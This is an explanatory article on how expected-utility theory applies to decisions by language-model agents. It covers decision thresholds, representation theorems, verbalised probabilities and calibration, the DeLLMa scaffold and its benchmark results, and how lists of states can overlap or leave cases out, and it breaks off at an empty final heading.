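# Expected-utility decisions by language-model agents and the limits of verbalised beliefs

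## States, beliefs, utilities and the rule that joins them

Expected-utility theory is the standard account in economics, statistics and philosophy of how to choose when the result depends on facts the chooser does not know. In this theory, a decision maker lists the ways those facts could turn out, gives each a probability, values the result of each action in each case, and takes the action with the highest average value, weighted by the probabilities.

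Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, now make or recommend many choices of this kind. A model working as an agent takes actions as well as answering questions. It has to decide whether to run a command, approve a claim or hand a case to a person, usually with incomplete information. Since 2024 researchers have asked such models to state the probabilities and values the theory requires, and have tested whether the models' choices fit them. Small models often act against their stated beliefs, while the strongest models of 2026 come much closer to acting on one consistent belief. How much the remaining gaps matter depends on the stakes, because an error of a few percentage points reverses only some choices.

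### The decision problem

The pieces are easiest to see in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Someone about to take a long walk must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The actions are taking it and leaving it. The states, meaning the possible ways the unknown facts could turn out, are rain and no rain. Each action in each state leads to an outcome: wet, dry but burdened, or dry and free. Every state has a probability, and every outcome has a utility, a number for how much the decision maker prefers it. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

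$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

where the sum runs over the states, $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, and $U(a,s)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ when $s$ is the true state. Suppose rain has probability 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for carrying the umbrella in any weather, 0 for getting wet and 10 for walking dry and free. Taking the umbrella scores 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

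### A go-or-stop choice

Many of the decisions that fall to agents have a simpler shape: go ahead, or stop. Suppose an agent can delete a set of old files. If nobody needs them, deletion gains G, the worth of the storage it frees. If somebody does, deletion loses L. Stopping changes nothing and has utility 0. With $p$ for the probability of harm,

$$EU(\text{go}) = (1-p)\,G - p\,L, \qquad EU(\text{stop}) = 0$$

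and going ahead is the better action whenever $p$ is below $G/(G+L)$. That value is the decision threshold, the probability at which the two actions have equal expected utility.

When L equals G, the threshold is 1/2, and the agent should delete unless harm is more likely than not. When L is 10G, the threshold is 1/11, about 9.1%, and when L is 1,000G, it is 1/1,001, just under 0.1%. Once L is much larger than G, the threshold is close to G/L, so each tenfold rise in the possible loss cuts the threshold roughly tenfold. The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to L, so doubling both changes nothing, and a very large bet with equal gains and losses still has a threshold of 1/2. A high-stakes choice here is one where one kind of error is far worse than the other, which pushes the threshold close to 0 or 1.

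An agent might believe that deleting the files has a 2% chance of causing harm, or a 0.01% chance. If the loss L is 10G, deleting is the better choice under either belief. If L is 1,000G, deleting has an expected utility of about −19G under the 2% belief and about +0.9G under the 0.01% belief, so choosing correctly requires distinguishing two probabilities that most people would describe in the same words.

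In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) give the threshold for intervening to prevent an event. Intervening is right once the event's probability reaches $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$, where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive (intervening for nothing) and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative (missing the event). If the intervention is stopping the deletion, a needless stop forgoes G and a missed harm incurs L, so the threshold is again G/(G+L). In one of their cases, a student may drop out of university. Needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is the right choice once the probability of dropping out reaches 9.1%. The cost ratios in their benchmark run from 10:1 to 1:10, which gives thresholds from 0.909 down to 0.091. This range covers many ordinary decision-support problems, but its lower end is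 still far above 0.1%, so a good score on the benchmark is only weak evidence about choices with a threshold that low.

### What the representation theorems prove

One argument for judging a gamble by its expected utility relies on repetition. By the laws of large numbers, the average utility over many independent, similar gambles is almost certain to be close to the expected utility of one of them. But many choices are made only once, and repeated choices are often not independent. The argument is weakest when a single loss could end the series.

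Most of the formal case therefore rests on representation theorems, which start from preferences and derive the numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are gambles whose chances are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out its four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, does not change their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries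 by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Continuity implies that, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people reject this when the outcome is death, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. In the deletion example, continuity makes L finite, so the threshold stays above zero however bad the harm. An agent that treated the harm as infinitely bad could go ahead only if it were certain that nothing would go wrong.

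The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous example in which people's actual choices violate the independence axiom. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function yields both preferences. Theorists still disagree about whether the fault lies in the people's choices or in the axiom.

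In 1954, Leonard Savage derived expected utility without assuming known chances. In his framework, an act assigns an outcome to each state. He showed that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms ranks them as if by expected utility, with a single probability function and a utility function that is again unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The idea is that someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the derivation considerably by using acts that lead to lotteries with known chances, while the states themselves have none.

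None of these theorems shows that the agent's probabilities are accurate. An agent can satisfy every axiom while putting the chance of harm from a deletion at 0.01%, even if one deletion in five does damage. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) points out that an evaluator can compare a language model's choices with an answer key or check whether they cohere with one another, and that a perfectly coherent agent may still disagree with the key because its beliefs or values differ from those behind the key. A good outcome doesn't prove that a decision was good either, because outcomes depend partly on luck.

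Philosophers also disagree about whether the probabilities that come out of a theorem are beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that the theorems neither characterise degrees of belief nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that an agent's preferences could satisfy Savage's axioms and have little to do with its actual beliefs, but treats the expected-utility reading as the best explanation of such preferences. Part of this question can be tested experimentally in language models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases per domain and found that, for the most capable models, one number inferred for each case could largely predict the responses.

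### What the rule takes for granted

The formula returns an answer whether or not its inputs are sound, so the conditions on them need stating one by one.

- **The states exclude one another and cover every possibility.** If "rain" and "heavy rain" are both on the list, heavy rain counts twice. If the list leaves out the state in which somebody needs the files, L never enters the sum at all.
- **The action does not change how likely the states are.** A smoker deciding whether to quit might take "I live to 80" as a state, but quitting alters its probability. Savage's approach needs a different state, such as how the smoker's body reacts to tobacco. Richard Jeffrey's later theory avoids the problem by making each probability conditional on the action.
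- **The probabilities obey the axioms of probability.** None is negative, the full list sums to 1, and the probability that one or other of two exclusive states holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. The standard theory also wants a single number for each state, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, points out; a belief of "between 1% and 5%" yields a range of expected utilities, and choosing then takes a further rule.
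- **Beliefs do not depend on what is at stake.** Savage's fourth axiom has this consequence: changing the size of a prize should not change which event the agent would rather stake it on. Raising L should move the threshold and leave $p$ where it was. To test this, Yamin and colleagues ask a model for a probability from the evidence alone, then present the same evidence with payoffs in a fresh conversation and compare the two figures.
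- **Differences between utilities have meaning.** Change the umbrella utilities from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8. The ranking of the outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the advice reverses. A bare ranking therefore cannot go into the formula.
- **Equivalent wordings lead to the same choice.** An instruction to act above a probability of 33%, a statement that misses cost twice as much as false alarms, and a bet at 2:1 odds all describe one decision in the experiments of Smolin and Wilder. An expected-utility maximiser would treat the three alike.

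### Probabilities from a language model

A verbalised belief is a probability that a model states in its output, either as a number or as a word such as "unlikely". In an early study, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to attach such labels to its answers. Arbitrary names ("john", "sam", "matt") worked very slightly better as labels than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest". Training can evidently tie almost any word to a level of confidence, whatever its usual meaning.

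A language model writes in small pieces of text, called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string of text, not the probability that the answer is true. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that next-token probabilities can be sharply concentrated while the question that matters for action stays open. The probabilities can also be spread out when a model is confident in one answer but could phrase it in many ways.

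Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change alone reversed whether the token score or the model's stated confidence looked better calibrated. Stated confidence, however, is less fine-grained. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two measures were similarly calibrated for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, with stated confidence often slightly ahead. But the stated values were frequently multiples of 5%, while fewer than 1% of the token probabilities were. When L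 is 1,000G, the threshold lies between 0 and 5%, where there are no multiples of 5%.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which it gives 70% happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, not of a single one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. With ten equal bins, all forecasts from 0 to 10% fall into the same bin. A model could therefore give 3% to a mixture of nearly harmless cases and cases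 with a 6% risk and still score well, but its forecasts would not help with a decision that depends on whether the risk exceeds 0.1%.

Developers seldom publish even calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none in any of them.

### Two ways to use the model

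A language model can make the choice itself. A user describes the situation, and the model either replies with an action or takes one. The probabilities and utilities stay implicit unless someone asks for them or infers them from a series of choices. Yamin and colleagues separately measure two problems that can arise. The model's belief may shift once payoffs appear, and its action may not follow from the belief it states in the same reply. The small models they tested, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, showed both problems before further training.

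The alternative is a scaffold, ordinary code that prompts the model for separate pieces of the decision and combines them by a fixed rule, as in *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The arithmetic is then correct by construction, and a person can inspect each input. For longer tasks with higher stakes, Papamarkou and colleagues favour a broader version, in which models make predictions and a separate controller tracks beliefs and picks actions. They accept that plain prompting works well in short, low-stakes tasks where mistakes are easy to fix, and that there is little evidence so far that it needs an explicit layer of probabilities to do better there.

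A drawback of a scaffold is that its code uses only the states and numbers it receives, whereas a model choosing directly can respond to a detail that nobody thought to list as a state. If L is 1,000G and the scaffold receives a probability of 0.05% when the true figure is 0.5%, it will wrongly delete the files even though its calculation is correct.

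## A procedure that asks a model for each part and computes the choice

In DeLLMa (Decision-making Large Language Model assistant), a language model rates how likely the possible states are and ranks the outcomes, and code computes the choice from its replies. Liu and colleagues at the University of Southern California released the method in February 2024 and presented a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. In their tests, GPT-4 chose much better with DeLLMa than when it answered directly. But the tests provide little evidence that the stated probabilities caused the improvement, and none of them involved a high-stakes choice.

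### Listing the states

The procedure starts from a goal, a list of actions and some background text. In one published problem, a farmer in California with 10 acres wants to know whether apples or avocados will be more profitable next year. The background text summarises a September 2021 report by the US Department of Agriculture and adds current prices and yields. Apples yield 19,000 pounds an acre at $0.244 a pound, or about $4,640 an acre. Avocados yield 2.87 tons an acre at $2,430 a ton, or about $6,970 an acre. The summary also mentions drought, wildfires and shipping problems, any of which could change these figures.

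To build the states, the model names $k$ unknown factors and gives each a few possible values. A state consists of one value for every factor, so $k$ factors with $\ell$ values each produce $\ell^k$ states. The apple-or-avocado problem has six factors: the climate, supply-chain disruption, and the change in price and in yield for each fruit. With three values each, they produce 729 states. The experiment's full set of seven fruits has sixteen factors and about 43 million states. The model can't rate that many one by one, so it rates the values of each factor separately.

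In the fruit experiment, Liu and colleagues listed the sixteen factors in the prompt and asked the model for the three most likely values of each. The model therefore could not omit a price or a yield, which it might do if it had to list the unknowns in an unfamiliar problem itself.

### Turning words into probabilities

The model describes each value of a factor with one of six phrases: "very likely", "likely", "somewhat likely", "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Code then looks up a number for each phrase in a dictionary. Liu and colleagues listed these numbers in the first version of their paper, but the final version only mentions the dictionary. The numbers run from 6 for "very likely" down to 1 for "very unlikely", in steps of one. Dividing each number by the total for its factor gives a probability. In an example from Liu and colleagues' conference slides, three kinds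 of weather score 1, 4 and 3, which become probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8.

Applied to the phrases GPT-4 chose for the farmer's problem, the dictionary gives these probabilities:

| Factor | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | continued drought: very likely, 50.0% | mild improvement: somewhat likely, 33.3% | significant improvement: unlikely, 16.7% |
| Supply-chain disruption | minor: somewhat likely, 33.3% | moderate: likely, 41.7% | severe: somewhat unlikely, 25.0% |
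| Apple price | increase: somewhat likely, 33.3% | no change: likely, 41.7% | decrease: somewhat unlikely, 25.0% |
| Apple yield | increase: somewhat unlikely, 25.0% | no change: likely, 41.7% | decrease: somewhat likely, 33.3% |
| Avocado price | increase: likely, 45.5% | no change: somewhat likely, 36.4% | decrease: unlikely, 18.2% |
| Avocado yield | increase: unlikely, 18.2% | no change: somewhat likely, 36.4% | decrease: likely, 45.5% |

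The same phrase can get different probabilities under this rule. "Likely" means 41.7% for an unchanged apple price and 45.5% for a higher avocado price, because the other two values in each row have different scores. "Very likely" means only 50% for continued drought.

The probability of a whole state is the product of the probabilities of its values:

$$\pi(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{V(w_{i,\theta_i})}{\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} V(w_{ij})}$$

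Here $\theta$ is the state, $\theta_i$ is the value of factor $i$ in that state, $w_{ij}$ is the phrase the model chose for value $j$ of factor $i$, and $V$ is the dictionary. In one state, drought continues, disruptions are minor, apple prices and yields stay the same, avocado prices rise and avocado yields fall. Its probability is 0.500 × 0.333 × 0.417 × 0.417 × 0.455 × 0.455, or about 0.6%. Multiplying the probabilities treats the factors as independent, although a poor avocado harvest would normally raise avocado prices.

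Code draws a sample of the states, 64 in the main experiments, instead of going through all of them. It generates each state by picking a value for each factor at random with the probabilities above.

### Turning rankings into a choice

Next, the scaffold needs a utility for each action in each sampled state. Code pairs each of the 64 states with both fruits, which makes 128 state-action pairs such as "avocados, in a year of continued drought and higher avocado prices". Using the same states for both fruits keeps the comparison fair, since with separate samples one fruit might look better only because its sample happened to contain milder weather.

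Code then shuffles the pairs and gives them to the model in batches of 32, and the model ranks the pairs in each batch from most to least preferred. In the fruit problems, a quarter of the pairs in each batch also appear in the next one. Without this overlap, the rankings would not show whether the best pair in one batch was better or worse than the worst pair in another. In the only batch ranking that Liu and colleagues published for this problem, GPT-4's first choice was a scenario in which drought continues but avocado prices and yields both rise.

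A ranking of 32 pairs implies 496 comparisons, since every pair beats all those below it. DeLLMa fits a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons, a standard statistical method for turning wins and losses into scores. It gives each pair a score $u$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance. Liu and colleagues' released code then rescales the scores with an adjustable setting called a temperature, so the gaps between the final utilities depend partly on the setting the programmer chooses.

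The last step averages the utilities for each action over the sampled states $S$:

$$\widehat{EU}(a) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\theta \in S} U(\theta,a)$$

If avocados averaged 0.42 and apples 0.38, for example, the program would return avocados. For a choice among four fruits, Liu and colleagues report that this procedure took ten calls to GPT-4 and about forty times as many tokens as a direct question.

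The extra text does make some mistakes visible. In a choice between avocados and grapes, GPT-4 explained its top-ranked pair partly by an increase in avocado yield, although the yield decreased in the scenario.

The ranking prompt also departs from the theory by repeating the model's likelihood phrases above the pairs to be ranked. The utility $U(\theta,a)$ should measure how good the outcome is if $\theta$ happens, and the chance of $\theta$ should enter only through the sampling. In a choice between apples and grapefruit, GPT-4 justified its top-ranked pair partly by noting that continued drought was very likely and a stable apple yield likely. A model's explanation is only weak evidence of what produced its ranking. But if the likelihoods did influence the ranking, probable states counted twice, once because the sample contained more of them and again because they received higher scores.

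### The original tests

Liu and colleagues built two sets of 120 problems. The fruit problems cover every combination of two or more fruits from a list of seven: apple, avocado, grape, grapefruit, lemon, peach and pear. The correct answer is the fruit with the highest price times yield in the following year's official statistics. The stock problems cover combinations of seven investments, such as Nvidia, GameStop and a fund that tracks the US market. The model receives 24 months of prices and chooses one investment to buy on December 1, 2023 and sell on December 29. The correct answer is the one with the highest return.

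For comparison, GPT-4 also made the choices itself, using three methods. One asked for an answer directly, and another took the majority of five replies. The third, based on chain-of-thought prompting, had the model list the unknown factors, state how likely they were, and then choose. All three did poorly, and with larger sets of options they often scored below random guessing.

The chain-of-thought result is the most informative because GPT-4 also listed factors and stated likelihoods there, but had no concrete scenarios to rank and no code to do the averaging. So for this model, stating probabilities before choosing was not enough to produce good choices.

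DeLLMa's best runs with GPT-4 got 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the stock problems right. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 33.3% and 35.0% at a similar cost per problem. This comparison differs in both model and method, since o1-preview answered the question directly while the older GPT-4 worked inside the scaffold. On the fruit problems, DeLLMa also improved on direct answers from two other models of the time, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are poor evidence about whether a model of late 2026 would benefit from the scaffold.

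The researchers also tested the rankings. They and five volunteers judged 412 comparisons between state-action pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them 68.4% of the time. The human judges agreed with one another 67.0% of the time, so GPT-4's preferences were about as close to a typical person's as another person's would be. This is reassuring about ordinary comparisons but less so about disasters, because an agreement rate gives a mistake about a disaster the same weight as a mistake about two similar harvests.

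### One harvest behind 120 answers

All 120 fruit problems share one answer key, the order in which seven fruits finished in a single year, so the fruit score is not the result of 120 separate trials. The best fruit is the right answer in all 63 problems that include it, and the runner-up is right in 31 more. Someone who knew only which fruits would finish first and second would get at least 94 problems right, or 78%, which is more than DeLLMa scored. The stock problems have the same structure, with one month in place of one year.

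Random guessing would score about 30% on average, so o1-preview did barely better than chance. But the problems share an answer key, so a single mistaken comparison can lower a score substantially. On the figures in the prompt, grapefruit brings in about $11,120 an acre and apples about $4,640. When asked directly, GPT-4 multiplied price by yield and chose grapefruit. Apples did better the following year, so the answer counted as wrong. Anyone who chose grapefruit for the same reason would be wrong in all 32 problems that offer both fruits.

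It is not clear that grapefruit was the worse bet. It had earned more than twice as much per acre as apples, and a farmer in 2021 would have needed a strong reason to expect that lead to vanish. DeLLMa received credit for choosing apples, but the scenario that GPT-4 ranked first for apples, which Liu and colleagues print, is odd. In it, apple prices rise and apple yields stay the same, while grapefruit prices and yields both rise. Apple prices would have to more than double for apples to earn as much as grapefruit.

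The paper contains two more cases in which the direct answer was counted as wrong and DeLLMa's as right. In one, GPT-4 chose lemons over pears after calculating that lemons brought in $9,972 an acre and pears $8,814. In the other, it chose grapes over avocados because it reasoned that the larger tonnage made grapes more profitable per acre. Multiplying the figures gives about $6,280 for grapes and $6,970 for avocados, so doing this calculation would have corrected the answer.

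Liu and colleagues argue that direct prompting fails because the model echoes the tone of the report instead of working through what might happen. That may be true in general, but two of their three examples penalised GPT-4 for following the current figures, and the third involved an arithmetic error.

Another weakness is that GPT-4 may have seen the results of the 2022 harvest in training, since the harvest was over well before the experiments of January 2024. For the stock problems, the researchers chose a recent month to guard against this. Every method that used GPT-4 would have had access to the same knowledge, so it cannot by itself explain why DeLLMa did better. A stronger test would cover many harvests, so that the luck of any one year averaged out.

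### How much the probabilities contributed

Liu and colleagues also reran the fruit problems with altered forecasts, this time with 16 sampled states per action, which lowers all the scores. One version made every value of a factor equally likely, another removed a factor at random, and a third added redundant or unrepresentative factors.

| Forecasts used | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
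| The model's own | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Every value equally likely | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor removed | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Extra factors added | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

When the model's probabilities were discarded, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 each solved two fewer of the 120 problems. Each solved six fewer when a single factor was missing. Claude 3 solved ten fewer without its own probabilities, but the problems overlap so heavily that it is hard to judge whether this larger drop is substantial. For example, swapping the second- and third-best fruits in a method's order of preference would change its answer in 16 problems.

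Part of the explanation is that the dictionary keeps the probabilities fairly close to even. All the figures in the farmer's table lie between 16.7% and 50%, so setting each to one third changes them only modestly. Also, if the ranking prompt still contained the likelihood phrases, the model could still have used them even though the sampling no longer did.

Direct measurements of forecast quality support the same conclusion. The researchers looked up what had happened to each factor and computed the negative log-likelihood, which averages $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the value that occurred. Lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored 1.11, Gemini 1.5 scored 1.09 and Claude 3 scored 1.20. An even split over three values would score $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 therefore did about as well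 as an even split, and Claude 3 did worse. It is puzzling, then, that Claude 3 lost ten problems when an even split replaced its forecasts, since the even split was apparently more accurate.

Liu and colleagues describe the forecasts as reasonably well calibrated, citing expected calibration errors of 0.062 for GPT-4, 0.064 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.142 for Claude 3. They also scored the same forecasts against "true" values picked at random. GPT-4's error then averaged 0.135, with a standard deviation of 0.092 across 100 trials. Its actual error of 0.062 is less than one standard deviation below that average, so it could easily be luck. The same holds for the other two models. The test covered only sixteen factors and one year of outcomes, so it could hardly have shown more.

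Good probabilities could still be useful in such a scaffold, since the forecasts here contained little information and the problems may not have needed much. DeLLMa beat the other prompts on both sets of problems, and on the fruit problems it did so with all three models, so something in it helped. This was most likely the step in which the model compares many concrete scenarios.

### A small chance of ruin

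DeLLMa is intended for expensive, one-off decisions, but a wrong answer in these tests cost fairly little. The paper's chart of average fruit revenue, as a share of the best available, starts at 70%, and the one for stocks starts at 40%. No option could bankrupt the farmer or leave the trader in debt. The paper warns that using the system without safeguards could lead to significant losses, and recommends extensive field tests or a human analyst's judgement alongside it.

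The procedure also handles rare disasters badly. It asks for the three most likely values of each factor, which leaves out unlikely ones. For example, the market summary mentions wildfires, but the worst climate value listed for the farmer's problem is continued drought. Because the probabilities of the three listed values add up to 100%, a destructive fire gets a probability of zero. If it were listed, even as "very unlikely", the dictionary would give it a probability of at least 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

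Sampling could lead to the wrong choice even with an accurate forecast. In the file-deletion example with L at 1,000G, a 0.5% chance of harm is well above the decision threshold, so the agent should stop. But 64 random draws would contain no harmful state about 73% of the time. In those cases deletion would have the higher average utility, whatever utility the scaffold assigned to the harm.

Code could avoid this by including the harmful state in every sample and weighting it by its probability. The ranking step would still be a problem, because a ranking does not show how much worse the harm is than the other outcomes.

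### Later scaffolds

Later methods keep the division of labour but change what the model describes. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has models reason over structured lists of actions, their attributes and the constraints on them. An explicit constraint may be useful when one error is far worse than another. A rule such as "never delete files without a backup" excludes an action however good its average outcome looks. It requires no estimate of a tiny probability, but someone has to think of the rule beforehand.

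*LAMDA*, short for Large Language Model as Decision Analyst, takes its structure from decision analysis, the profession that helps organisations make hard choices. Analysts often draw an influence diagram, which has nodes for the decision, the uncertain facts and the values at stake, and arrows showing which affect which. Drawing one normally takes training and a lot of reading. LAMDA prompts a language model to produce the parts of the diagram from a written description, checks them, and has the model regenerate any that have problems. It includes a new set of typical decision problems for testing.

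For the farmer, such a diagram could have arrows from the climate to both yields and from the avocado yield to the avocado price. The forecast could then make a higher price more likely after a bad harvest, which DeLLMa's separate factors cannot do. The arrows also require more forecasts. With three possible avocado yields, the model has to forecast the avocado price once for each.

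## Whether the stated probabilities fit together

If a model forecasts the avocado price separately for each possible harvest, the average of those forecasts, weighted by the probability of each harvest, should match its answer to a direct question about the price. Expected-utility calculations assume this agreement. Without it, a scaffold may recommend different actions depending on which of two equivalent questions its programmer chose. Strong models from 2025 and 2026 are largely consistent when they give related probabilities in one conversation, but less so across separate conversations. Even consistent probabilities can lead to poor decisions if the list of states is badly chosen.

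### Lists that overlap or leave something out

Suppose a model lists three states for the file-deletion problem: a customer needs the files (2%), the legal department needs them (2%), and nobody needs them (96%). The first two states can overlap, because a customer's lawsuit would make both true. Checking that the probabilities sum to 100% would miss this error. If both are true in 1% of cases, the chance that somebody needs the files is 3%. Adding the two entries gives 4%, which overstates the expected loss by a third.

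Overlap between harmful states at least errs on the side of caution, whereas omitting a harmful state makes the action look safer than it is. In the 1954 book that set out his axioms, Leonard Savage discussed how far a list of states can be simplified, and he called a simplified list a "small world". In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. Two states are enough, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten, although each covers countless situations that differ in other ways.

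A small world ignores distinctions between situations, but every situation must still fall under one of its states. DeLLMa's list of states for the California climate doesn't meet this condition because it has no entry for a destructive wildfire.

An extra entry for "anything else" would close the gap, but someone has to choose a probability and a utility for it. If L is 1,000G, a 1% chance of "anything else" with the full loss L is enough to rule out the deletion, even if every named harm is impossible.

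A single state can also cover situations that call for different decisions. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) describes an investment agent in which a language model assigns probabilities to a few hidden states of the market. A single state called "Inflation Shock" would cover both a boom with rising prices and stagflation, in which prices rise while growth weakens. An investor would want different portfolios in the two, so one utility per portfolio can't be right for both. In Dixon's results, the "Crisis" state kept a high probability while markets did fairly well. Dixon suggests that it covered many kinds of worry, from recession fears to geopolitical shocks.

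The level of detail in a list can also affect the probabilities themselves. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why people judge the same event differently under different descriptions. In the theory, each description has a degree of support $s$, and the judged probability of one hypothesis against another is its share of their combined support. If an event $A$ consists of the exclusive parts $B$ and $C$, then

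$$s(A) \le s(B \text{ or } C) \le s(B) + s(C)$$

The first inequality is the unpacking effect, in which mentioning an event's parts tends to raise its judged probability. The second implies that the probabilities of the parts, judged one at a time, tend to add up to even more. A person might therefore give "somebody needs the files" a lower probability than "a customer, an auditor or the legal department needs the files", although the first description includes the second. If models behaved the same way, a scaffold could make an action look riskier just by naming more of the ways it might go wrong.

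*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested for these effects in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model with its reasoning mode off. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In most items, the labels were that a statement followed from a passage, contradicted it or did neither. When the researchers asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, which is above 1, as support theory predicts. Qwen's token probabilities summed to only 0.71.

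Neither system showed the unpacking effect found in people. Describing the alternatives to label A as "either B or C" rather than "not A" lowered their probability by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen. A programmer therefore can't rely on a correction for the human bias to make a model's probabilities right.

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, compared the probabilities given to broad categories with those given to the specific labels inside them, using 2,500 examples each for Jev and Laya, a small open model of the same type. A category's probability should equal the sum of its labels' probabilities. Joy measured the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match. This share averaged 22% to 35% for Jev and 42% to 69% for Laya, depending on the dataset.

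On a set of user requests with 150 possible labels, Joy also rebuilt the label probabilities by going through the categories first. This cut Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3, so neither a finer nor a coarser list works better in general. Part of the disagreement may come from the changed instructions and choices rather than from the hierarchy.

### When the action changes the state

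DeLLMa pairs the same sampled states with every action, which is correct only if the choice of action doesn't change the states' probabilities. The farmer's problem meets this condition, because planting avocados instead of apples does not affect the drought, and 10 acres of fruit is too little to change the market price.

Decisions at a child-welfare hotline don't meet the condition that each state has the same probability whichever action is taken. A worker who receives a report can investigate or close the case, and the natural states are that the child comes to harm or does not. Suppose harm loses 1,000 units of utility and investigating loses 50. The chance of harm is 20% if the worker closes the case and 5% if the worker investigates. Closing then has an expected utility of −200, and investigating has −50 − 50 = −100, so the worker should investigate.

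Now suppose a scaffold prompts a model for a single probability of harm, receives 10%, and applies it to both actions. Closing the case scores −100 and investigating scores −150. Closing would score 50 points higher at any probability, because the calculation assumes that investigating can't change the chance of harm. To avoid this error, the scaffold can prompt for the probability of harm under each action separately. It can also follow Savage and use states that specify what would happen under each action, such as "harm only if the case is closed".

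In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk from historical records in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Some people in the records had received help, which may have improved their outcomes, so a program trained on everyone can underestimate the risk to a person left without help. Zhang and Coston tested whether the models notice this problem. One remedy is to train only on people who received no help, provided the recorded features account for who got it.

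With no hint in the prompt, the share of responses whose code dealt with the problem was as follows:

| Setting | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

The newer models almost always wrote suitable code once the prompt described the intervention and the intended use of the predictions. When the prompt also specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, both groups wrote suitable code 99–100% of the time. The models therefore had the skill but often didn't apply it unprompted.

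In 57% of their child-welfare responses without a hint, the newer models acknowledged in the explanation that past decisions had affected the outcomes but did not account for this in the code. One response from GPT-6 Astra stated that its predictions described risk under historical screening practices. A careful human reader would notice that warning, but a scaffold that takes only the number would drop it. Zhang and Coston tested code rather than stated probabilities, so their percentages may not apply to a model that states a probability directly.

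### Several failures at once

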